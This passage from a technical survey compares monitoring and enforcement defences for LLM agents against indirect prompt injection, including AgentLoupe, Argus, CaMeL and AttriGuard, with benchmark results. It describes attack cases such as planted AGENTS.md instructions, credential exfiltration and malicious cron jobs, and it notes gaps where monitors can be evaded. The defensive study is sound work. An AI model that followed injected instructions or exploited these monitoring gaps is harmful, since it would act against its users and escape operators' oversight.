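If every contact passed a label on, nearly everything on a busy machine would soon be connected to everything else. A process with m inputs and n outputs has up to m × n possible flows between them, according to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020). A process that reads 100 files and writes 50 therefore has up to 5,000 possible flows, although each output may depend on only one or two inputs. An agent that stays open all day is a long-running process, and according to *HADES* (2024), such processes have this problem because a cautious monitor treats every input as a possible cause of every later output.

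AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by starting a new one at each independent prompt. Suppose an agent opens an instruction file that an earlier, compromised session wrote under label 12, and the agent's process inherits that label. When the user types a request, AgentLoupe assigns label 13 and writes one record that links 13 to 12. The agent's later actions carry only label 13, so the two sessions stay separate in the log, but an analyst can follow the link back to the session that wrote the file.

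AgentLoupe also prevents an older label from replacing a newer one and blocks labels from other sessions. It logs these blocked transfers as links. Users can exclude noisy sources or make labels expire after a set time, but an attacker might then escape detection by scheduling a job to run after the labels expire.

The new-prompt rule helps only with processes that send prompts, which cron never does. Under the rules in the table, cron would receive the agent's label when it opened the altered schedule and could then pass that label to every job it started, including an ordinary backup. Programs that collect logs from all the containers on a machine could spread labels in the same way. Bao and colleagues do not report whether unrelated jobs picked up a label in their tests.

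ActPlane, the kernel enforcement system by Zheng and colleagues, does not normally remove labels, so they accumulate. This suits rules that must hold for a whole session, such as "data from this password file must not reach the network". But files and processes can collect so many labels that the rules start to block legitimate work. The paper's practical remedy is to start a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels.

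AgentLoupe only observes, so a wrong label would mislead an investigator but wouldn't block anything. Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that a false attribution can do more damage than admitting that the source is unknown, because it can blame one agent for what another did. Their monitor links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits. This rule still failed in tests where evidence was missing, because a single remaining candidate could look like a unique match.

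### Two case studies

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5. In one case, the agent followed a request to install a scheduled job, which later opened a remote-control connection from outside the agent's process tree. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries under one label, covering the sequence from the request through the script to the connection. The second model rated the trace at threat level 5 with a confidence of 0.95 and identified both the scheduled job and the connection.

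The harmful instruction came from the user's request, so this tested tracing, not indirect prompt injection. If the instruction had come from a log line, the label should have spread the same way, and the captured model traffic should have contained the line. However, the single label covered five exchanges with the model, so an analyst would still have to read them to find the one that led to the script.

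The other case more closely resembles an attack through an agent's stored memory. In one session, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. The instruction was to run a harmless test command in response to an ordinary request. In a later, independent session, an agent read the file and silently ran the command when the user made such a request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries in two labelled chains and linked the chains through the file. The second model again rated the threat at level 5, with a confidence of 0.90, and identified the planted instruction, the departure from the user's intent and the unauthorized command.

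An application log of the later session might well show the command and the text of AGENTS.md, but not which earlier conversation put the instruction there. An operator needs that history to find other files changed during that earlier conversation. The history would be harder to recover if the agent kept its memory in a database, because one label on the database file could not distinguish thousands of notes.

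Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight could not have linked the events in either case. This follows from its design, but they did not run it on either one, and they list such a comparison as future work.

### Overhead and unmeasured errors

Bao and colleagues also ran AgentLoupe on the coding tasks they had used to time AgentSight, with label spreading switched on and off.

| Task | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, no label spreading | AgentLoupe |
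|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from spreading labels. This is clearest when compiling, because a compiler opens many files and rarely waits for the model. The negative figure indicates noise, since monitoring cannot make a compiler faster. An operations agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably not slow down noticeably.

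Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe passes a label on wrongly or loses one, which would require workloads in which they already knew every true connection. They also have not measured the second model's accuracy. The monitor traced two attacks successfully, which shows that the method can work, but an operator cannot tell from this how many harmless jobs would carry an agent's label after a week on a busy machine.

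### Agent-Warden

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a narrower system that tracks only processes and ordinary files. Each process or file either has a single mark or does not, and a mark means it has some connection to a monitored agent. Agent-Warden does not read prompts, so the mark cannot identify the conversation responsible.

Four rules spread the mark:

- A new process inherits it from its parent.
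- A marked process passes it to a file by writing to the file.
- A marked file passes it to a process that reads the file.
- A marked process passes it to its parent when it exits.

Cui and colleagues write the rules as one equation:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ ∨ (τₜ ⊗ Cₜ)

Here τₜ is a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each process and file, where 1 means marked. Cₜ is a matrix with a single 1, whose position gives the direction of event t, from process to file for a write and from file to process for a read. The symbol ⊗ means matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition, and ∨ means "or". If process p has a mark and writes to file f, the product puts a 1 in f's entry. The equation never removes a mark.

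The rules require a successful read or write, so they are stricter than AgentLoupe, which transfers the mark when a process opens a file. The exit rule is much looser. It keeps a short-lived helper process connected to its parent, but it marks the parent even if the parent never uses the helper's output.

In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two ways of storing marks and two kinds of processor. A trace from Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's application reports, ended before the monitoring script read the file. Cui and colleagues had designed the workload to produce a known chain, so the results show that the rules work reliably as written, but not how many unrelated processes would get a mark on a busy machine.

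In a separate example, Agent-Warden caught a read about 77 seconds into a run, tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. It increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%, averaged over 90 rounds of a synthetic workload that repeatedly created processes and handled files. This overhead looks lower than AgentLoupe's, but the workloads differ and Agent-Warden does less.

Agent-Warden's main gap for this report's purpose is that it could link an agent to a process that read a stolen key, but not to the network connection that sent the key out. It also misses files that programs access through memory mapping or io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. Its file marks disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear earlier if the kernel needs the memory, so the 77-second result does not establish that a mark would last overnight. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in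 memory, in eBPF maps, and Bao and colleagues do not describe saving them.

Labels can survive a restart if the monitor stores them on disk. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) stores them in extended attributes, small pieces of data that a file system keeps with each file. Its labels record whether data is trustworthy and who may read it, but not which conversation produced it. If FLOWSH loses the record of a file access, it assumes that the command may have read any file, which avoids missed connections but adds false ones. With this tracking, a shell command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in a simple sandbox, partly because FLOWSH starts an extra process to read the stored labels.

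### From one pod or machine to another

Ordinary pods on one machine share its kernel, so a label could in principle follow a file on a shared disk from one pod to another. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues report testing this or describe how a label would reach a different machine. Research on tracing attacks across machines suggests what doing so would require.

Each label would need to be unique across the cluster. AgentLoupe numbers its labels in increasing order, so two machines could both issue label 12. *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) identifies a file by the machine's hardware address and the file's inode number, device and creation time.

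The receiving machine also has to know which incoming data the label belongs to. TCP delivers bytes in order, so Ji and colleagues count the bytes at both ends of a connection and match them without sending anything extra. For UDP, which can lose packets, they add a four-byte number to each message. Their system recovered the correct data flows in every test, including one with 12 machines. It records programs and replays them later with detailed tracking inside each process. This took between one and twelve minutes per query, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop an attack. Linking two processes only because they shared a connection would be quicker, but Ji and colleagues warn that it creates too many false dependencies.

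Proxies are another obstacle. OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* describes an eBPF tool that can attach a trace identifier to the packets of an encrypted connection. Only other services that the tool monitors can read the identifier, and proxies that handle whole requests discard it with the original packets. If several requests share a connection, the identifier also cannot distinguish them. In Podala Narasimha's design, every tool call passes through a gateway, so a label would have to travel inside the tool request, as the design's trace identifier does.

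Every machine on the route would need a monitor, since Ji and colleagues can identify an unmonitored machine only by its address and port. Investigators would then have to translate addresses into pods. *KubeGuard* (2025) does this by comparing addresses and ports in system records with Kubernetes data on pods and services. It discards whatever it cannot match to a known service, which reduces the volume of data but might remove an attacker's outside address.

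Finally, a machine that receives a label has to decide whether to trust it, because an attacker who controls the sending machine could remove or forge labels. In *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières), a program on each machine translates local labels into ones that other machines understand. It exchanges a labelled message only if the owners of the data involved trust the corresponding program on the other machine.

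## Argus: checking system activity against the user's request

Argus, a defence that Kashyap and colleagues published in November 2026, first works out which files and network addresses the user's request covers. It then watches what the agent's processes do and can stop any operation the request doesn't cover. AgentLoupe, by contrast, can trace a command back to a conversation, but a second model still has to judge whether the user wanted it.

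Argus combines eBPF programs in the kernel with a daemon (a background program) that runs under a different user account from the agent. The kernel programs can quickly check an operation against a list, but they cannot look up names or call a language model, so the daemon does both. Argus requires no changes to the agent's code.

### Capturing the request

Argus reads the agent's model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "system", but the user role doesn't prove that the user wrote the message, because some agent programs also give that role to tool results. An injected instruction in a log line could then look like a request from the user.

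Argus therefore accepts a user message only if the same text reached the agent through a channel the kernel can observe. The channel can be the command line that started the agent, its terminal or standard input, or a local socket (a connection between programs on one machine) that the administrator has configured. Text from a log or web page doesn't arrive through these channels. If Argus cannot read the agent's encryption library, it takes the request directly from these channels.

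Argus adds the permissions from each new request to those from earlier requests in the session. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to edit a configuration file in the morning, and in the afternoon asks only for a summary of errors. If a log line then contains an instruction to change the same file, Argus would still treat the change as permitted.

Many operations agents start work when an alert or ticket arrives, without anyone typing at a terminal. An operator could pass the ticket through the local socket, but Argus would then treat the ticket's text as the user's request. A customer who wrote the ticket would therefore determine what the agent may do. Kashyap and colleagues do not discuss this case, which could be common in clusters.

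### Permissions derived from the request

To derive permissions, the daemon gives a language model only the text of the request. The model lists every file, host and address the request names, along with any rights it implies to read, modify or delete a file or to send data to a host. The daemon then discards any target that does not appear word for word in the request. It also discards a right to modify or delete if the model cannot quote words from the request that support it.

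These checks make it hard for the model to generate a permission with no basis in the user's request, but they could miss cases where the model misinterprets the request. For example, "Do not edit config.yaml" contains "edit config.yaml", so Argus relies on the model to interpret the "not" correctly.

Most tasks need more files than the user names, so Argus also lets the agent read and change anything in its working directory and delete files it created there. An administrator can approve other hosts, such as a public package registry, and directories for temporary files, but injected text cannot extend these lists.

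Before Argus, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) applied the same general idea in *Contextual Agent Security*. They had a model write rules for each task from the request and from context the developer trusted, such as a list of email addresses. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the rules allowed messages to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line and forbade deleting anything. With the rules, an agent completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks, compared with 14 without them. When they planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages, the rules blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told the agent to do what urgent emails asked.

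*TraceGrant* (2026) also derives a contract from the request before the agent reads anything from the network. Documents can fill in missing details later, but the model's own choice of a detail is not enough to authorize an action.

Deriving permissions from a request is difficult when the request leaves the details to a document. For example, *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to get the amount and account from the bill, where an attacker can add a note with instructions to make a second payment. A rule that allows the payment tool would allow both payments.

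Weng and colleagues' Argus is unrelated to Kashyap and colleagues' system of the same name. It checks tool calls instead of system calls and divides what the agent has read into benign and anomalous passages. It allows a call that changes something only if the call fits the user's original task and the benign passages support it. In 320 attack scenarios, the system reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%. Agents using it completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack.

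Kashyap and colleagues' Argus does not divide documents in this way. When the agent is about to take a risky action on a target it got from a document, a second model judges whether the task requires that action.

### Holding an operation and checking it

Argus immediately allows file reads, new processes and writes inside the working directory, though it may check some of them afterwards. It holds operations that could affect something beyond the task: sending data over a network, changing files outside the permitted directories, and deleting or replacing a file that existed before the session.

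If such an operation is not on the kernel's list of permissions, Argus pauses the process and cancels the system call before it takes effect. The daemon then makes up to three checks:

1. **Exact match:** it compares the file name with the names in the request.
2. **Path resolution:** it works out which file the path actually leads to, following any links, and checks that file's permissions. For network connections, it checks whether the address belongs to an authorized host.
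3. **A model's judgment:** it asks a language model whether the operation is consistent with the request. The model receives the request, the derived permissions, the operation, the commands that led to it and any sensitive files the agent has opened. It has to approve the operation with a confidence of at least 0.7.

If a check succeeds, Argus resumes the process and the kernel repeats the system call. The model's approval does not add a lasting permission to the kernel's list. If no answer arrives in time, Argus ends the process.

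In one of Kashyap and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a summary of a report and the agent runs a command to delete it. Path resolution finds the right file, but the request only gives permission to read it. The model rejects the deletion with a confidence of 0.95 because summarising a report doesn't require deleting it.

The model receives commands, file names and host names, which an attacker may have chosen. It does not receive the agent's conversation, where injected text might include arguments for its own approval. Its prompt instructs it to treat any instruction in the material it receives as a sign of an attack. An attacker therefore has much less room to influence this model than to influence AgentSight's judge, but could still succeed.

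### Tracking secrets

Checking operations one at a time can miss a theft that takes several steps. For example, an agent might read a credential, pack it into an archive and upload the archive to a package registry that the administrator has approved. Argus uses taint tracking to connect these steps.

It starts with a list of sensitive files, such as SSH keys, Amazon credentials and `.env` files, where developers often store passwords. A process that opens one becomes tainted. The taint lasts for the whole session and spreads to files the process then opens for writing, processes that receive its output and processes it starts. A tainted process can send data to a destination the user named. If the destination is only on the administrator's list, the model has to approve the transfer.

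Commands return their output to the agent through a pipe, so one sensitive read can taint the agent and every command it runs afterwards. Tainting later commands is useful because the model might copy the secret into one of them. But the agent must also keep contacting its model provider, which the user probably didn't name in the request. Kashyap and colleagues do not explain how Argus handles that connection once the agent is tainted. Refusing it would stop the agent, but allowing it could send the secret to the provider.

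In a cluster, an operator would also have to decide whether to list the service account token as sensitive. If it is listed, any `kubectl` command that reads the token becomes tainted, and soon the agent does too. Otherwise, a script can read the token without becoming tainted. Fetching a Secret through the Kubernetes API would not by itself taint anything, because the Secret reaches the agent over the network instead of from a listed file.

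### A test-fixing task with an injected upload

Kashyap and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in `~/proj`. One of the files the agent reads contains an injected instruction to upload an Amazon credential to an outside host.

| Process | What it does | How Argus responds |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Reads a test file | Allows it, because the file is not sensitive |
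| Python | Changes a source file | Allows it, because the file is in the project |
| `pip`, a package installer | Connects to `pypi.org`, a package registry | Allows it, because the administrator approved the host and `pip` is untainted |
| `cat`, which prints files | Reads the Amazon credentials | Allows the read and taints `cat` |
| `curl`, which transfers data | Receives the credentials from `cat` | Taints `curl` |
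| `curl` | Tries to connect to the outside host | Holds the connection, checks it and ends `curl` |

The administrator has not approved the outside host, and the request does not name it. The model then classifies the credential upload as unrelated to fixing a test. Argus would have held a connection to an unapproved host even without taint tracking. Taint tracking would have mattered if the upload had gone to `pypi.org`.

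Argus ends only `curl` and any processes it started. The agent sees that the command failed and can continue fixing the test. Ending the whole session would discard the agent's work and let anyone who could plant text in a log interrupt the agent at will. Argus does end the session after ten interventions, so that an injected instruction cannot cause endless attempts.

It is unclear how much information the agent receives from Argus about the failure. Kashyap and colleagues promise structured feedback, but when describing the mechanism they mention only the command's exit status, a number that shows whether it succeeded. In tests of ActPlane by Zheng and colleagues, agents corrected their behaviour after 97.7% of detected violations when they received an explanation of the rule, but after only 31.4% when they received a generic refusal. Those tests covered ordinary rule violations, but an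 agent influenced by injected text might also recover better with an explanation.

Argus's record connects the user's request to the credential read and the attempted upload, but it doesn't identify the injected line. Investigators have to look for that line in the conversation, which Argus stores for them but doesn't use to decide what to allow.

### The ORBIT benchmark

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark called ORBIT to test Argus. ORBIT contains 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which an agent runs real shell commands instead of simulated tools. Eight of its nine suites have 15 attack scenarios each, made by pairing five user tasks with three injected texts. The ninth has six scenarios, written to test Argus's permission rules. Another suite targets Argus itself, and none of its attacks disabled the monitor.

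The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it leaves a specific trace, such as a particular file or network event. It checks for this trace directly rather than relying on Argus's alerts, so Argus gets no credit for detecting an attack too late. The researchers ran every scenario five times per model and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any run, which is stricter than measuring the success rate per attempt.

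The published totals for attack success cover two different sets of scenarios. Adding up the results for each suite shows that the totals without Argus cover 111 scenarios and leave out the suite that targets the monitor. With Argus, the published total for GPT-5.1 is 38.9%, or 49 successful attacks in all 126 scenarios. All 49 were among the 111 scenarios, which gives a rate of 44.1% on that set. The table uses the 111 scenarios for attack success and the full benchmark for the other columns.

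| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False positives | User tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 98.4%, 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

The correction changes the average reduction in attack success only modestly, from the published 28.6 percentage points to 27.3. Argus helped with all four models, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded with three of them.

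Some of the successful attacks on GPT-5.1 arguably shouldn't count against Argus. In one suite, the malicious instruction is in the user's own task, and Kashyap and colleagues exclude such attacks from those Argus is meant to stop. That suite accounts for 14 of the 49 successful attacks. Without it, GPT-5.1's attack success rate with Argus would be 36.5%. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 would rise to 32.3% and 42.7%, because no attack in that suite succeeded against them with Argus running.

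Argus did worse in the six scenarios written to probe the permission rules. Three of the attacks succeeded against each of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 with Argus running, no fewer than without it. Six scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but the average result may not hold against an attacker who knows the rules.

The task completion figures come from the attack scenarios, according to the table of results by suite, although the paper's conclusion attributes them to harmless runs. GPT-5.1 failed two user tasks both with and without Argus, so the drop in its published figure from 98.4% to 98.2% is another effect of mixing the two sets. Stopping individual commands evidently did little to prevent agents from finishing their work. The high completion rate without Argus also shows that GPT-5.1 usually did what both the user and the attacker asked, as Nguyen and colleagues found with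 GPT-5.

Argus's false positive rate depended heavily on the model, even with the same settings. Argus raised alarms in 12 of the 43 harmless scenarios with GLM-5.2, two with Sonnet 4.6 and none with the other models. Models can carry out the same task through different commands and connections, so an operator who switches models would have to measure the rate again. Even for the models with no false alarms, the true rate could be several per cent, because 43 scenarios are too few to rule that out.

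The overhead of running Argus is mostly unknown. Attaching it to an agent took 21.2 milliseconds on average, and Kashyap and colleagues call the overhead negligible. But they do not report how long Argus held operations, which would include the time for a language model to answer. They also describe a test of confidence thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 for that model, but do not give the results.

### Attacks that resemble ordinary work

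The next table shows how many of the 15 attacks in each suite succeeded without and with Argus. It covers the six suites in which the injected text was in material the agent retrieved and the attack did not target Argus.

| Source of the injected text | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from automated builds | 15 → 0 | 15 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 12 → 3 |
| Runbook, to steal a credential | 15 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
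| Documentation, to run a command | 15 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Local file | 15 → 8 | 15 → 8 | 2 → 0 | 15 → 12 |
| Web page | 15 → 8 | 15 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 13 → 12 |
| Search results | 15 → 12 | 15 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 9 |

Across the four models, Argus reduced successful attacks from 78 to 10 in the first three suites, but only from 135 to 88 in the last three. The build-log result is encouraging for operations agents, which also read logs to find out why something failed.

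Kashyap and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attacks do. Running an unexpected program or connecting to a suspicious address stands out, but attacks in the last three suites use file reads, searches and web requests, which are also part of normal work. The fixed checks provide little evidence of these attacks, so detecting them depends on the model's judgment.

The design adds to the difficulty because Argus never holds a file read. If an injected instruction makes the agent read an ordinary file unrelated to the task, Argus only logs the read. Argus could still catch the attack if the agent tries to send the contents somewhere, but because the file was not on the sensitive list, the agent could send them to any approved host without a further check.

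A model with better judgment could help, but making the model stricter would not necessarily be enough. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alarm in all five harmless web tasks and still failed to stop 12 of the 15 web attacks.

Requests to the Kubernetes API would probably cause a similar problem. Every `kubectl` command connects to the same API server, whether it lists pods or scales a checkout service to zero. If the administrator has approved that server and the command is untainted, Argus allows the connection without calling the model, so an injected command would look like any other connection to the server. Argus could distinguish it only if something else triggered a call to the model, which would receive the command's arguments. An operator would still need rules at the gateway or API server to control what each request does.

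### Comparison with CaMeL and DataSentinel

Kashyap and colleagues also tested other defences with GPT-5.1. Marking tool results as untrusted, or telling the model to ignore instructions in them, had almost no effect, and the attack success rate stayed above 96% on the 111 scenarios. The results for two stronger defences cover all 126 scenarios, so they can be compared directly with the published figure for Argus.

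| Defence | Attack success | False positives | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 77.8% | 20.9% | 100.0% |
| CaMeL | 45.2% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
| Argus | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) check retrieved text before the agent reads it. They tell a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contained an instruction that distracted it. They trained this model to be especially easy to distract, using injected texts that they repeatedly adapted to escape detection.

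Liu and colleagues reported that, in their tests, DataSentinel had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. On ORBIT, it flagged 9 of the 43 harmless scenarios, and most attacks succeeded. Legitimate instructions in runbooks and documentation may have caused the false alarms, because they can distract a model trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues also found the method less effective when the injected task is the same kind as the user's. DataSentinel does not use the user's request or the agent's next actions, so neither can help it resolve an ambiguous text.

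CaMeL came much closer to Argus. As Kashyap and colleagues describe it, CaMeL has the agent write a structured plan, then runs it in its own Python interpreter, which tracks where data came from and checks each tool call against a policy. They attribute CaMeL's lower task completion to policies that also block legitimate actions. But they do not explain how they adapted CaMeL to an agent that works through shell commands, so the adaptation may account for some of the lower completion.

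Argus let 49 attacks succeed and CaMeL let 57, a difference too small to show that Argus is better at stopping attacks. The comparison also favors Argus because 15 of the 126 scenarios target its own monitor, and it scored perfectly on these with GPT-5.1. Kashyap and colleagues do not give CaMeL's results by suite, so CaMeL could have stopped more attacks than Argus on the other 111. The difference in completed tasks is much larger and is better evidence for Argus. It also matters to operators that Argus works with an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires a redesign.

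### Where ActPlane and ContractWarden get their rules

ActPlane and ContractWarden also enforce rules in the kernel, but they get their rules from different sources. In ActPlane, the agent can write rules for itself. Zheng and colleagues chose this approach after studying the instruction files in 64 software projects. Of 1,127 rules whose violation would be visible in system activity or file contents, only 26.4% specified all the necessary commands and paths. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project. For instance, "run the tests before committing" doesn't specify the test command, but an agent that has read the project can work it out.

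An agent that has read injected text might write weak rules, so ActPlane also loads some rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions to these rules but cannot remove any. Kashyap and colleagues classify ActPlane as not deriving its rules from the user's request. This is fair for rules that the agent writes during a task, but ActPlane can also use rules derived from the request.

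Zheng and colleagues ran a safety test of ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Before the agent started, a separate model wrote fixed rules from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these cases (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. The dangerous actions were part of the tasks, so these results do not measure protection against indirect prompt injection.

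The rules in that test list what the agent must not do, whereas Argus lists what the agent may do. For 58 of the tasks, the description gave the model nothing concrete to forbid, so ActPlane had no rules to enforce. This would be a problem with prompt injection, because a harmless request doesn't indicate what an attacker will ask for. A fixed rule against sending credentials over the network could still help, whatever the request.

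ContractWarden asks a person to decide. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, start with a list of assets, such as files and directories, that the operator wants to protect. For each task, a model suggests one of three settings for each asset, and a person makes the final choice:

- **Allow** adds no restriction.
- **Deny** blocks access.
- **No egress** allows the task to read the asset but blocks network access for any process that does so, and for any process that receives data from it.

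The task's first process cannot start until these settings are in the kernel. An injected instruction that the agent reads later cannot change them. The system also checks each attempt to send data, so a process cannot get around the restriction by opening a connection before it reads the asset.

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. Cui and colleagues designed the tests around their own system and ran scripted programs instead of agents. The tests show that the kernel applies the settings reliably, but they don't show whether people choose good settings. On workloads that constantly opened and read files, ContractWarden added 12% to 13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a faster physical machine. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide.

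An agent that responds to alerts at night can't practically wait for a person to confirm every task. The no-egress setting could also cut an agent off from its model, because command output reaches the agent through a pipe, which would pass the restriction on to the agent, and ContractWarden has no exceptions for particular destinations.

However, an explicit choice about each asset works even when the request is vague. If a user asks why checkout is slow without naming a file or host, Argus would have to rely on the working directory, the administrator's lists and the model's judgment. A ContractWarden user could still deny access to the payment credentials for that task. An operator could make such choices in advance for the most sensitive assets and use request-based permissions for the rest, but none of the three papers tests this combination.

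### One machine and one process tree

Kashyap and colleagues ran all their experiments in one Linux virtual machine with two virtual processors. They used a single agent program, mini-swe-agent, which acts only through shell commands. They did not test Argus in Kubernetes or on a machine running many agents at once.

Argus assumes that everything done for a task happens in one process tree, so, like AgentSight, it cannot follow what a tool server in another pod does. A second copy of Argus beside the tool server would observe those actions, but it would have no user request to check them against.

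The same limit applies when several agents share the work. Podala Narasimha's design has one agent read the logs and another plan the repair. If a log line misled the first agent and the second then made a harmful change, neither copy of Argus would have the whole sequence.

Kashyap and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a way for copies of Argus to exchange authenticated records of where data and actions came from. The difficult part would be preventing a compromised agent from using the exchange to give another agent more permissions than its user's request allows.

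## AttriGuard: testing whether outside text caused the tool call

Kashyap and colleagues' Argus would have difficulty telling one `kubectl` command from another. AttriGuard, which He and colleagues introduced in March 2026, checks the tool call itself before it runs. It tests whether the agent would still make the call if the logs, tickets and web pages it has read had less influence on its actions. If the agent no longer makes the call, that outside text probably caused it, not the user's request.

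Suppose again that an engineer asks only for a summary of errors, and a log line leads the agent to scale a test service to zero. AttriGuard gives the same model the engineer's request again, with a version of the log that keeps the facts but sounds less like an instruction. The model would probably just write the summary, so AttriGuard would block the scaling call. If the engineer had asked for the scaling, the model should propose it again whatever the log contained.

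### How much outside text influences a call

The agent's context at step t, Hₜ, holds the user's task, the past actions and the observations (the tool results). He and colleagues imagine a second context, Hₜ⁽⁰⁾, with the same task and actions, in which the observations still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. For a proposed call c, they define the control effect of the outside text as

CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c)

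where pₜ(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call in the real context, and pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c) is the probability in the imagined one. For example, if an injected log line raises the probability of scaling a service to zero from 0.1% to 80%, the control effect is about 6.7 (using natural logarithms). If the engineer requested the scaling and the log raises the probability only from 90% to 95%, the control effect is about 0.05.

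An operator usually can't compute this, because commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities and nobody can construct the imagined context exactly. AttriGuard approximates it with a yes-or-no test. It runs the same model on a weakened version of the outside text and checks whether the model still makes an equivalent call.

AttriGuard weakens the text by rewriting everything the agent has read in the same way, regardless of which call it is testing. It can't remove only the passages that caused the call, because it would already have to know which passages those were.

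### Replaying one step

When the agent proposes one or more tool calls, AttriGuard holds them and has a separate model rewrite the latest tool results. AttriGuard then gives the agent's model the user's task, the original past actions and the rewritten results, and collects the calls the model proposes. It never runs these replayed calls and uses them only for comparison.

AttriGuard's replay keeps the earlier actions from the real run, so a different next call is more likely to come from the change in the outside text. If the model restarted the task instead, it might list the pods before reading the logs rather than afterwards, and within a few steps the two runs could differ for harmless reasons.

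The rewriting has three levels, and each level includes the previous ones. The examples come from the paper.

| Level | What the rewriting adds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns code-like structures into prose | `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` | "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." |
| 2 | Turns instructions into descriptions | "You should send the report" | "The text states that the report should be sent." |
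| 3 | Weakens claims that an action is necessary | "Payment to A is required to complete this task" | "The text claims that payment to A is relevant to the task." |

He and colleagues used level 2 for most of their tests. With GPT-4.1-mini and one of the stronger attack texts, 12.2% of attacks succeeded at level 1 and none at levels 2 or 3. Besides changing the tone, level 2 deletes any passage presented as a message to the AI system, according to the rewriting instructions in the paper's appendix. The attack text in this test was presented as such a message, so deletion may account for much of the improvement. An injected log line that reads like an ordinary runbook step would get only the milder rewriting rather than being deleted.

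The agent works from the original text because rewriting can lose details it needs. When the researchers had the agent act on the rewritten text alone, all the attacks still failed, but the agent completed only 61.8% of harmless tasks, down from 70.6% under the normal design.

### Comparing the calls

A model may word an email differently each time it writes one, so AttriGuard does not require the two calls to be identical. It blocks the original call if the replay contains no call to the same function. It allows the call if both the function and the arguments match, apart from trivial differences such as field order. If the function matches but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call is still consistent with the user's task. This judge receives the task and both versions of the call, but not the outside text. When strict matching replaced the judge, the agent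 completed 64.7% of harmless tasks and security did not improve.

The rewriting has to preserve facts. In an example from He and colleagues, a web page's language determines whether the agent emails Alice or Bob. An English page, which calls for an email to Alice, is still in English after rewriting, so the agent should still email Alice in the replay. If the page also contains an instruction to email Carol, the replay includes only a description of that instruction, so the agent should no longer email Carol.

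When a call fails the test, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning that tells the agent to continue with the user's task. An operator would learn which call AttriGuard blocked, but not which line of the log caused it, because the rewriting changes all the outside text at once.

The method may work less well for agents whose only function runs shell commands, because the function names always match and the result depends entirely on the arguments. He and colleagues also expect the test to be harder in settings that consist only of code or other formal structures, where facts and instructions can take the same form. Many cluster logs and configuration files are close to this. For example, the attack on the operator's token in the Kubernetes tool server used one structured log line.

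### Results on two benchmarks

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They tried four fixed attack texts on 882 task pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary user tasks with injected ones. No attack succeeded with AttriGuard running. Without it, the average success rate was 16.9% for Gemini and 15.5% for Llama. The researchers excluded another 62 pairs as outside the defence's scope, either because the attack needed no tool call or because the user's request left the choice of action to the outside text.

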